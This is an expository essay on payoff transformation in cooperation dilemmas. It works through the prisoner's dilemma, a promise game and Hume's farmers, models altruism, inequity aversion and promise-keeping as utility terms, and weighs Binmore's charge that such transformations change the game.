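# Payoff transformation in cooperation dilemmas and the objection that it changes the game

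## The prisoner's dilemma, the promise problem and what payoffs measure

Payoff transformation is a way of explaining or bringing about cooperation between parties who seem to have good reason not to cooperate. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes a situation with a table of payoffs, which are numbers that record how well each party does under each combination of choices. In a cooperation dilemma, self-interest leads the parties to one outcome when they would all prefer another. A payoff transformation adjusts the payoffs to include a concern that the original table leaves out, such as a taste for fairness or a dislike of breaking promises. If that concern has enough weight, cooperation can become the better choice.

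Critics answer that changing the players' payoffs replaces the dilemma with an easier game, so it does not show that cooperation is rational in the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a solution that tacitly alters the payoffs as "a disguised way of changing the subject". Whether that charge is fair depends on what the payoffs measure, and two small games raise this question.

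### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game its story so that an audience of psychologists could understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells it roughly as follows. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

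*Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) uses small whole numbers as the game's payoffs. Adam chooses a row and Eve a column at the same time, and they play once. Binmore calls the choices "dove" and "hawk", but the more usual names are "cooperate" and "defect". Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
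| **Adam defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The encyclopedia gives an example that fits these numbers exactly. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, but each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Each decides separately whether to give their cap to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each ends up with 2, and if neither gives, each stays at 1. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. Any exchange of goods in which neither side can be sure the other will deliver has this payoff structure.

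If Eve cooperates, Adam gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Eve defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperating. Adam can reason this way without guessing what Eve will do or even knowing her payoffs. Eve can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

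Dominance is enough to solve this game, but many games have no dominant choices, so theorists also use a broader idea. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who switches from it alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player gains by switching to defection (3 against 2), and in the two cells where only one player cooperates, the cooperator gains by switching (1 against 0). Theorists care about this property, Binmore explains, because if an authoritative book recommended any other pair of choices as the rational ones, at least one of its readers would do better to ignore the advice. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this one is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

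The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. From highest payoff to lowest, a player's outcomes must rank as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Raising the 3 to 300 does not change the argument for defecting.

Letting the players talk beforehand doesn't remove the dilemma, though many people first think it would, and popular versions of the story encourage the idea by stressing that the prisoners are in separate cells. Suppose Adam and Eve meet before they choose. They will probably agree to cooperate, since 2 each is better than 1 each. But each still faces the same payoffs when choosing. If Adam thinks Eve will keep the agreement, he can get 3 instead of 2 by breaking it. If he thinks she will break it, he can get 1 instead of 0 by breaking it too. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk" because nobody enforces them and they don't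 change the payoffs.

Taking turns does not help either. Suppose Adam chooses first and Eve sees his choice before making hers. *Backward induction* solves games of this kind by working out what the last player would do in each position, then what the earlier player should do knowing that. If Adam has cooperated, Eve gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he has defected, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She defects either way. Adam can foresee this, so he defects too, getting 1 instead of the 0 he would get by cooperating.

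### The promise game

The turn-taking version is close to an everyday problem in which one person, the truster, decides whether to rely on another's word, and the other, the promisor, then decides whether to keep it. If the truster declines, both stay at 1. The other payoffs come from the table above.

| What happens | Truster gets | Promisor gets |
|---|---|---|
| The truster does not rely on the promise | 1 | 1 |
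| The truster relies and the promisor keeps the promise | 2 | 2 |
| The truster relies and the promisor breaks the promise | 0 | 3 |

Backward induction starts with the promisor's choice. If the truster relies, a promisor who cares only about his own payoff will break his word, because that gives him 3 instead of 2. The truster foresees this and refuses, because relying would give her 0 and refusing gives her 1. Both end up with 1, although a kept promise would have given them 2 each. The promisor would therefore want to bind himself to perform if he could, because nobody will deal with him otherwise.

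Here only the promisor is tempted to cheat. The truster would be happy to cooperate with a promisor who was going to perform, since she gains nothing by cheating him. *The Trust Paradox*, by the economist Harvey James (2001), surveys work on what he calls the Trust-Honor Game, in which the second party always does better by exploiting trust and the first party, knowing this, withholds it. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the promise game gives the payoffs of James's game with its gains and losses all set at 1. A remedy for the promise game therefore has to change what the promisor will do and let the truster know of the change, while a remedy for the prisoner's dilemma has to work on both players.

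Real trusters are seldom certain that the other side will cheat. Suppose the truster thinks the promisor will perform with probability *p*. Relying then gives her 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*p*, against a sure 1 if she refuses. She should rely when 2*p* is greater than 1, that is, when the chance of performance exceeds one half. In an experimental paper on trust, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, use the general version of this threshold:

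*(sure payoff − bad payoff) / (good payoff − bad payoff)*

In the promise game, the threshold is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0), or one half. It rises with the amount the truster stands to lose. If a broken promise left her with −9 instead of 0, the threshold would be 10/11, and she would need to be about 91 per cent sure that the promisor would keep his word. The promisor's gain from cheating does not appear in the formula, though a truster who knows that he stands to gain 30 instead of 3 may well lower her estimate of *p*.

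The ranking of the outcomes is enough to show that defecting dominates, but the break-even threshold of one half also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs. Game theorists call payoffs that only rank outcomes *ordinal*, and payoffs whose relative gaps are also meaningful *cardinal*.

### Hume's two farmers

The promise problem is much older than game theory. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume imagines two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would benefit if the first helped with the second's harvest today and the second returned the favour tomorrow. But neither feels much kindness for the other, and the one who would have to work first expects no help in return, so he doesn't help. The next day, his neighbour doesn't help him either. The seasons change, Hume writes, and "both of us lose our harvests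 for want of mutual confidence and security".

The farmer who works first is the truster. If he stays at home, each man harvests alone (1 and 1). If he helps and his neighbour reciprocates, both do well (2 and 2). If he helps and his neighbour does not, he has lost a day's labour and his neighbour has gained one without returning it (0 and 3). By the time the neighbour decides, his own corn is already in the barn, so his choice cannot affect it. Nobody in the story has promised anything. Hume uses it to explain why people needed to invent promising.

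In explaining how promises were invented, Hume considers the route that payoff transformation takes and rejects it. He thinks moralists and politicians cannot hope to make people less selfish or more grateful, since only an omnipotent being could "new-mould the human mind", but they can point the same selfish passions in a better direction. A promise is a form of words by which people accept the penalty of never being trusted again if they break it, and those who expect to need their neighbours next year have a selfish reason to avoid that penalty. According to Hume, a moral sentiment attaches to the practice only later, so that people come to feel bound by their word as well as interested in keeping it.

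In the previous century, Thomas Hobbes had looked to the state to enforce promises. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates his reasoning with two people who agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is built, its owner gains by refusing to help build the second, unless a government punishes people who break promises.

Repeated dealings and courts both discourage defection by penalizing it later. A cheated partner stops cooperating, or a judge imposes a fine larger than the gain from cheating. If the penalty is large enough, even a wholly selfish agent can do better by keeping their word. The hard case for altruism, fairness or a dislike of promise-breaking is therefore a single encounter with no judge and no future dealings.

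### Material payoffs and utilities

The numbers in both tables have had no unit so far, and they can be read in two ways. They may be *material payoffs*, meaning what each player gets in money, resources or other outside goods, excluding any concern for other people or for promises. Or they may be *utilities*, which represent everything a player cares about in an outcome, including moral concerns. The same encounter can therefore be described as a *material game*, with material payoffs in the cells, or as an *effective game*, with the players' utilities in the cells. A payoff transformation is a rule for converting the material game into the effective game.

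A player who cares only about its own money ranks outcomes the same way whether payoffs are given in money or in utilities, which may be why people so easily confuse the two. The rankings can differ once the player cares about anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that utilities can represent any concern, so a prisoner's dilemma does not require selfish players. Its example is two saintly women who want nothing for themselves. One wishes to feed the children of Calcutta, the other the children of Bogotá. Each names a city to an aid agency, which gives the most if they name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and the least if each names her own.

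Suppose the agency gives 10 million to a city that both women name, 8 million split equally if each names the other's city, and 4 million split equally if each names her own. If the Bogotá saint names Calcutta, the Calcutta saint gets 10 million for her children by naming Calcutta too, but only 4 million by naming Bogotá. If the Bogotá saint names Bogotá, the Calcutta saint gets 2 million by naming Calcutta and nothing by naming Bogotá. So she names Calcutta in either case, and by the same reasoning her counterpart names Bogotá. Each city receives 2 million, when it would have received 4 million if each woman had named the other's city. This is a true prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are utilities, even though neither woman is selfish.

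The reverse can happen too. Two prisoners may face sentences that follow the classic pattern, but be so ashamed of helping to bring about the worse joint result that they would rather spend extra years in prison. Their sentences then form a prisoner's dilemma but their utilities do not, because silence is the better choice for each of them.

The premises needed in the argument for defecting therefore depend on whether the numbers in the matrix are utilities or material payoffs. Utilities already include the players' motives, so the argument needs no further premise about them. (What it means for a number to represent what a player cares about is disputed, and much of the objection that transformation changes the game depends on it.) If the numbers are material payoffs, the argument must also assume that the players care only about their own material gain, or at least that their other concerns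 are too weak to reverse the ranking. That assumption is a psychological claim and can be false.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment at Harvard, which had much the same structure as the promise game, provides evidence that money and utility differ. A first player could take a sure $10 or leave the outcome to an anonymous second player, who could either reward the trust, giving both players $15, or betray it, leaving the first player with $8 and the second with $22. By the formula above, a first player who counted only dollars and did not mind risk should have trusted whenever the chance of a good outcome was above about 0.29. When asked for the lowest chance they would accept, first players said 0.54 on average. Another group faced the same sums for themselves and a second person, but a draw of marbles from an urn decided the result, and that group asked for only 0.32.

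Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike being betrayed, apart from losing the money. If people otherwise value dollars at face value, someone who demands a 0.54 chance of a good outcome is treating the $8 that follows a betrayal as worth about $4. Someone who demands a 0.32 chance when the outcome depends on luck is treating the same $8 as worth about $7.65. The same dollar payoff can therefore have different utilities, depending on how it comes about.

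Bohnet and Zeckhauser argued that, under their procedure, the odds people expected should not affect the minimum they named. But *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* later found that people named lower minimums when they faced worse prospects. If the first players at Harvard expected better odds from a fellow participant than from an urn whose contents nobody had explained to them, that optimism would explain some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.32, and their aversion to betrayal would be weaker than the gap suggests.

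## How a concern for fairness or promises alters the payoffs

A theorist who wants to explain cooperation by a concern for fairness or a dislike of betrayal needs a rule that specifies which concern counts, how much it counts, and in which outcomes. Different rules turn the prisoner's dilemma into different games. In some, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, while in others it is better only for a player who expects the other to cooperate.

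### The given matrix and the effective matrix

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built a theory of relationships around payoff transformation in 1978. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) summarises it. People begin with a *given matrix*, which shows what each would get from each combination of choices if they considered only their own immediate interests. They then transform it into an *effective matrix* by considering wider concerns, such as how the other person will fare. The effective matrix is more closely linked to what they do. Suppose a couple's flat needs cleaning and each partner would rather leave it to the other. If one of them comes to think it unfair to sit and watch, that partner may prefer to clean together, though the work is just as unpleasant.

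Kelley and Thibaut's given matrix is close to what the previous section called the material game, but it already reflects each person's needs and skills. Their effective matrix corresponds to the effective game, but their transformations include a concern for long-term consequences. Later penalties are a separate remedy for the dilemma, so the transformations below add only a concern for the other player or for promises.

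*Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) describes payoff transformation in general terms. A player's utility is a function of both players' material payoffs, and the particular function is the player's *social value orientation*. The transformation changes the utilities, but the player still maximises expected utility. The paper's example is a grandparent who tries to lose a board game to a child.

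Colman and colleagues list five orientations. The table below applies each one to the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. The first row shows the original payoffs.

| Orientation | Utility | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | own payoff | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | defect |
| Altruistic | other's payoff | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | cooperate |
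| Cooperative | sum of the two | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | cooperate |
| Competitive | own minus other's | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | defect |
| Equality-seeking | minus the gap between them | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | same as the other |

A player who cares only about equality wants to match the other's choice and is as content with 1 each as with 2 each. Few people are likely to be so indifferent to their own share, so most models of fairness add a weighted term for equality to the player's own payoff.

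Psychologists also measure how large that weight is. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) object to sorting people into a few categories, because willingness to sacrifice for others comes in degrees. Their test has six scales, each offering a range of ways to divide money between oneself and a stranger. On one scale, people can keep any amount from 50 to 100, and the stranger gets 150 minus that amount. To score the test, the researchers average what a person keeps and what the person gives, subtract 50 from each average, and take the angle whose tangent is the giving result divided by the keeping result. People who care only about their own money score near 0 degrees, and those who want the largest combined total score between about 37 and 53. Of 46 people who took the test twice, 41 landed in the same category both times. Murphy and colleagues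 treat narrow self-interest as one orientation among many, which they see as extending rational choice theory rather than threatening it.

### Altruism

The simplest weighted rule adds to a player's own payoff some fraction *a* of the other player's. If *a* is 0 the player is selfish, and if *a* is 1 the player cares about the other's payoff as much as their own. The player's utilities then become:

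| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 + 2*a* | 3*a* |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 + *a* |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 2 + 2*a* > 3, and against a defector when 3*a* > 1 + *a*. Both conditions hold exactly when *a* is greater than 1/2. Above that weight cooperation dominates, and below it defection dominates, as it does for a selfish player.

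The two conditions coincide because cooperating in this table always costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. An altruist therefore cooperates whenever 2*a* exceeds 1. In other prisoner's dilemmas the conditions can differ. If the payoff for cooperating alone is −1 instead of 0, an altruist needs *a* above 1/3 to cooperate with a cooperator but above 1 to cooperate with a defector. A player with *a* = 1/2 would then cooperate only if the other seemed likely to cooperate.

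In the original table, a player whose weight exceeds 1/2 will cooperate without needing to trust the other player. Two such players get 2 each. An altruist who meets a selfish player gets 0 while the selfish player gets 3, but the altruist would make the same choice again, since 3*a* is greater than 1 + *a*. A weight this high is well within the range that psychologists treat as ordinary. Someone who applied the altruist's formula to all six of Murphy and colleagues' scales would be classed as prosocial once *a* passed about 0.41, so a person with a weight of 0.45 would count as prosocial and still defect here.

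### Inequity aversion

Many people who would share a gain equally would not give it all away. To capture this, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a utility function with two weights. For two players it is:

*utility = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)*

The first weight, α, measures how much a player minds being behind, and the second, β, measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, the player would throw a dollar away to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α.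 A player with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a richer opponent's payoff by $1.25.

The dilemma contains two unequal outcomes, each with a gap of 3, so the utilities become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −3α |
| **Player defects** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 − 3β, compared with 2 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once β reaches 1/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large α and β are, because a player who cooperates with a defector ends up behind and gets −3α instead of 1.

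With β above 1/3, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, a name that Colman and colleagues trace to Amartya Sen. It is closely related to the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Talking beforehand changed nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can help here because a player who expects the other to keep an agreement prefers to keep it too. Team reasoning, in which each player asks what the pair should do, is another proposed way to reach the better equilibrium, mutual cooperation, and it doesn't change the payoffs.

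How confident an inequity-averse player must be depends on both weights. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is better when:

*p > (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β)*

With α and β both at 1/2, the player must be more than 83 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate. Raising α, the weight on being behind, to 2 with β unchanged lifts this threshold above 93 per cent, because the player then loses more if the partner defects. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on the weights, the threshold always stays above two thirds. A dislike of inequality can therefore make mutual cooperation stable without doing much to bring it about between strangers.

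Inequity aversion does not sustain cooperation with a selfish partner. A selfish player defects whatever the other does, and an inequity-averse player who knows this defects too, so both get 1. Fehr and Schmidt derive a similar result for larger groups. When several players decide how much to pay towards something that benefits them all, a single selfish member can, under some conditions, stop everyone from contributing, even if the others care a great deal about equity.

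### A cost for breaking a promise

Neither of these formulas includes a term for promises, so Adam and Eve's utilities would be the same whether they had agreed to cooperate or never spoken. A *fidelity term* lowers a player's utility in outcomes where that player has broken a promise. Suppose both have promised to cooperate, and that breaking the promise lowers a player's utility by *c*, in addition to any material effects.

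| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − *c* |
| **Adam defects** | 3 − *c*, 0 | 1 − *c*, 1 − *c* |

If Eve cooperates, Adam does better by cooperating when 2 is greater than 3 − *c*. If she defects, he does better by cooperating when 0 is greater than 1 − *c*. Both conditions hold when *c* exceeds 1, so cooperation then dominates for Adam.

Game theorists label a player's four payoffs by letter: *T* for the temptation to defect alone, *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation, *P* for the punishment of mutual defection, and *S* for the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Breaking the promise gains a player *T* − *R* against a cooperator and *P* − *S* against a defector, before subtracting *c*, the penalty for breaking it. Cooperation dominates when *c* exceeds both gains. If *c* lies between them, the player's best choice depends on what the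 other does. Suppose again that the sucker's payoff is −1, so that *P* − *S* is 2 while *T* − *R* is still 1. A *c* of 1.5 is then enough to make Adam keep his promise if he expects his partner to cooperate, but not if he expects his partner to defect.

Such a term has an odd feature. Adam pays the full *c* for defecting even when Eve has broken the same promise, so anyone who knows about his scruple can exploit it and leave him with 0. Most people think that one side's breach releases the other. *Conditional fidelity* builds this in by counting the cost only when the other party has kept its side. Mutual defection is then worth 1 again instead of 1 − *c*, and the game looks like this to Adam:

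| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Adam defects** | 3 − *c* | 1 |

When the conditional cost *c* is above 1, this is an assurance game. If Adam thinks that Eve will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating gives him 2*p* on average, and defecting gives him *p*(3 − *c*) + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/*c*. Adam must be more than 80 per cent sure that Eve will cooperate if *c* is 1.25, more than 50 per cent sure if *c* is 2, and more than 10 per cent sure if *c* is 10.

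The required confidence thus falls towards zero as the cost rises, whereas inequity aversion never brought it down to two thirds. This is partly because Fehr and Schmidt's β cannot reach 1, so the utility of defecting on a cooperator, 3 − 3β, stays above zero in their model, while *c* can make it arbitrarily low. Their formula also lowers the utility of being cheated to −3α, whereas conditional fidelity leaves it at 0. But players still need some trust at any finite *c*. Two players with a conditional cost of 4 would both keep their word to a partner they trusted, but both would defect if each put the other's chance of cooperating at one in five.

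In the promise game, the two versions of fidelity have the same effect. The promisor chooses only after the truster has relied on him, so she has already done her part and the condition is met. He gets 2 for keeping the promise and 3 − *c* for breaking it, so he keeps it when *c* exceeds 1. The truster's payoffs have not changed, so she should rely on him when she thinks his *c* is more likely than not to exceed 1.

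### When the stakes grow

When *c*, the amount that breaking a promise subtracts from the promisor's payoff, is fixed, he will break his word if the stakes are high enough. If every material payoff in the promise game is multiplied by *k*, refusing gives both players *k*, a kept promise gives them 2*k* each, and a broken one gives the truster 0 and the promisor 3*k*. The promisor gains *k* by cheating, so he keeps his word only while *c* exceeds *k*, and promises fail when keeping them would be worth the most. With a *c* of 5, he can be trusted when the stakes are four times the original, but not when they are ten times. A truster who knows this will refuse, and each player ends up with 10 instead of the 20 a kept promise would have given them.

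Altruism and inequity aversion don't have this problem, because in those formulas the concern scales with the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by *k* multiplies every utility by *k*, so the thresholds for *a* and β don't change.

A fidelity term could similarly grow with the stakes, with or without a limit. The strongest version replaces the numerical term with a ranking that puts promise-keeping above every other good, so the agent compares options first by whether they break a promise and uses payoffs only to settle ties. The figures below illustrate the four possibilities, with the gain from cheating equal to *k*.

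| Fidelity term | Cost of breaking at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 100 | Promise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 5 | while *k* is below 5 |
| Rises towards a ceiling of 10, as 10*k*/(*k* + 4) | 2 | 9.6 | while *k* is below 6 |
| Proportional, 1.5*k* | 1.5 | 150 | at any *k* |
| Ranked above all payoffs | no finite cost | no finite cost | at any *k* |

Any term with a ceiling fails once the gain from cheating exceeds the ceiling, and it can fail earlier, as the second row does at 6. But a ceiling also limits how much the agent will sacrifice to keep its word, which matters if keeping a promise could become ruinous.

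Whether the proportional term is an improvement depends largely on what it is proportional to. Suppose cheating reduces the promisor's payoff by 1.5 times what the truster loses. In the original game she loses 2, so the reduction is 3, which outweighs his gain of 1. Now suppose another buyer offers him far more for the goods he promised her, so that cheating brings him 30 instead of 3. Her loss is still 2 and the reduction is still 3, so he breaks his promise to gain 28. If the reduction is instead 1.5 times his own gain, it always exceeds that gain, and he never breaks a promise for gain. Such an agent is hard to tell from one that ranks promises first.

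That ranking gives the truster the most assurance and demands the most of the agent. An agent who has promised to meet a colleague for lunch may not stop on the way to help at an accident, because no amount of good done there can outweigh breaking the promise. The demands become more extreme under uncertainty. If one route to lunch lowers the chance of arriving late by one in a million, the agent must take it, even if that means losing everything it owns. And when two promises conflict, the ranking doesn't settle what to do without a further rule for comparing one broken promise with another.

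### Outcomes and acts

Altruistic and inequity-averse players care only about how the payoffs are distributed, while a player with a fidelity term also cares whether promises were kept. After mutual defection each player has 1, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives that outcome a utility of 1 whether or not anyone made a promise. With an unconditional fidelity term, the utility is 1 if nobody made a promise and 1 − *c* if both players broke one. No function of the two material payoffs alone can produce both numbers, so the general form of Colman and colleagues is too narrow to express fidelity. To include it, a theorist must describe each outcome by its promises as well as its payoffs.

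A fidelity term can produce cooperation where concern for the other party's payoff does not, and vice versa. Suppose a promisor can keep his word, leaving both parties with 2, or break it, leaving himself with 5 and the truster with 1. Someone who weighs the truster's payoff equally with his own will break it, since the total rises from 4 to 6. An inequity-averse promisor will also break it unless his β is at least 3/4. A promisor with a fidelity term keeps his word if *c* exceeds 3. Hume's farmers have promised each other nothing, so a fidelity term doesn't change their payoffs, but a second farmer with an altruistic weight above 1/2 would return the first one's help and save both harvests.

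Concerns about acts need not involve promises. Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and to hurt those who hurt them. In his model, an action is fair if the intention behind it is kind, and the kindness of the intention depends on how equitably the action divides the payoffs. Economists call returning help or harm in this way reciprocity, and *Why social preferences matter* stresses that reciprocators respond to friendly or hostile acts even when they expect no material gain. Conditional fidelity is similar, because whether one's own breach counts as wrong depends on what the other player does.

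Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that intentions matter but left them out of their formula. Modelling intentions requires psychological game theory, which they considered much harder to apply, and Rabin's version covered only games in which two players choose at the same time. A rule based on outcomes is simpler and can be applied to markets and large groups, but it cannot represent a promise as a reason in its own right. In a later survey of the field, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) put preferences for honesty under a separate heading from equality, efficiency and revenge.

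### When altruism makes things worse

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), Corts uses a simple game-theoretic model to show two ways in which more concern for others can do harm. The examples here illustrate his results with made-up numbers.

Altruistic preferences can create coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. Suppose two colleagues have a report to finish. The finished report is worth 2 to each of them, and finishing it takes one person's evening, which that person values at 3. If both stay late, the second evening is wasted. Selfish colleagues both go home, since staying would mean giving up 3 for a benefit of at most 2, and their total is 0. Now suppose each cares about the other's payoff as much as their own. If one stays, the total is 1, because the person who stays loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each therefore wants to stay if the other is leaving, and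 to leave if the other is staying. If they cannot confer, each may stay, believing the other has gone home. Each has then given up 3 to gain 2, and the total is −2, which is worse than the selfish outcome.

Corts also shows that when people care about others but care about themselves more, total welfare can be lower than among selfish people, even without a coordination problem. Suppose a brother can save or spend his money, and his sister can then decide whether to help him if he runs out. If he saves, he has 6 and she has 10. If he spends and she does not help, he has 1 and she still has 10. If he spends and she helps, he has 8 and she has 7.

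A selfish sister would refuse to help, since she gets 10 by refusing and 7 by helping. A selfish brother who foresees this saves his money, and their payoffs total 16. Suppose instead that each adds half of the other's payoff to their own. Once he has spent the money, she compares 7 + 4 for helping with 10 + 0.5 for refusing, and she helps. Foreseeing this, he compares 8 + 3.5 for spending with 6 + 5 for saving. He spends, and their total falls to 15. If he had cared about her payoff as much as his own, he would have compared the totals of 15 and 16 and saved the money.

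## The charge of changing the game, premise by premise

With a large enough fidelity term, Adam and Eve keep their promises and each gets 2 instead of 1. Ken Binmore, the game theorist whose payoff table this example uses, would reply that they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma "trivial", defends the standard conclusion that rational players defect, and asks why some scholars feel such a need to deny the obvious.

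Applied to promises, his objection runs as follows:

1. The payoffs in a game are utilities, and they already include everything the players care about.
2. A game is a prisoner's dilemma only if each player's utilities rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cooperating alone.
3. An agent that cares enough about keeping its promises, and has promised to cooperate, does not rank the outcomes in that order.
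4. So this agent is not playing a prisoner's dilemma.
5. So a proof that it should cooperate is not a proof that anyone should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

Premise 1 comes from a rule about method in Binmore's *Playing Fair* (1994). Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, collects the relevant passages. On Binmore's account, a theorist first models a game by deciding what the players can do, what they know and what each outcome is worth to them, then analyses it by holding all of that fixed and working out what they will choose. Amartya Sen had argued that people also act from sympathy and commitment. Binmore replies that such motives belong in the payoffs from the start, and that a theorist should not bring them in later to overturn the result.

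Lehtinen, who disagrees with Binmore about much else, finds this rule reasonable and points out that game theorists have always accepted it. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows what it implies. If a prisoner would feel guilty about going free while his partner serves twenty years, his payoff for that outcome is lower than his own sentence alone suggests. It is lower still if his partner's friends might attack him. When both prisoners have threatening friends, each can expect the other to honour an agreement to stay silent, but "in terms of utility this is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma". Akin does not object to this, and calls adjusting the payoffs the classic way of stabilising cooperation.

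Premise 3 holds only for an agent that cares enough. In the original game, a fidelity cost of 0.5 gives Adam 2.5 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, so he still does better by defecting. The order changes once the cost reaches 1. No cost can make cooperation Adam's better choice and leave him in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff order that defines the dilemma makes defecting better. The same is true of altruism, fairness or any other concern a theorist adds to the payoffs.

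One player's scruple is enough to end the dilemma, but it may not produce mutual cooperation, because a selfish Eve still defects and exploits the other player's scruple.

The argument's five steps only establish which game a proof is about, so they don't depend on defecting being rational in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* (2015), the philosopher David Gauthier denies that it is, but he could still accept all five steps.

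### Solving and dissolving

Solving the prisoner's dilemma means showing that players have good reason to cooperate even when their utilities have the defining order, while dissolving it means showing that their utilities do not have that order, either because they never did or because something has changed them. The dilemma is dissolved in this sense for the two prisoners whose shame outweighed the extra years in prison. Each preferred to stay silent, so explaining their silence requires no special theory of rational choice.

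People who write about altruism sometimes confuse solving a prisoner's dilemma with preventing one. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, discusses an article by C. L. Sheng, who showed that many situations that would be prisoner's dilemmas for egoists are harmless for altruists. Sheng concluded that his approach served the purpose of "solving the prisoner's dilemma". Tilley thinks that Sheng meant "preventing", and that even this claim is too strong, because altruists can have prisoner's dilemmas of their own.

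Binmore's charge applies to anyone who offers a transformation as a solution in the strict sense, but not to someone who says that people often cooperate because they hate breaking promises. That is an explanation of what people do, and its truth does not depend on what the game is called. The charge also does not show that dissolving a dilemma is pointless, since doing so could still save both harvests for Hume's farmers. Whether to change people's preferences for that purpose is a separate question, and in a review of *Playing Fair* Eric Rasmusen criticised Binmore for setting it aside.

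### Payoffs as a record of choices

Premise 1 requires that the payoffs leave out nothing the players care about. Binmore meets this requirement by treating payoffs as *revealed preferences*. Economists developed this idea from the 1930s onwards, hoping to explain choices without guessing what goes on in people's heads. If Adam takes an apple when he could have had a pear, he has revealed a preference for the apple, and the economist gives it the higher payoff.

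Binmore applies the method to the prisoner's dilemma in passages that Lehtinen quotes. The theorist first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If he would defect, the theorist assigns a larger number to defecting alone than to mutual cooperation. The theorist then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to defect. If he would defect again, the theorist assigns a larger number to mutual defection than to cooperating alone. Adam's choice evidently does not depend on what he knows about Eve's, so if he is consistent he will defect whatever he guesses about her. On this view, it is "nonsense" to say that Adam defects because defecting has the higher utility, since the theorist gave it the higher utility because Adam would choose it.

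If Binmore is right, premise 1 cannot fail, because any motive that affects what Adam would do, whether guilt, spite or loyalty to his word, has already affected the payoff numbers. The charge of changing the game also becomes almost true by definition, since players who cooperate have shown that they were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore drew this conclusion himself, and in 1998 he wrote that the endless dispute over the game rests on "the simplest of misunderstandings".

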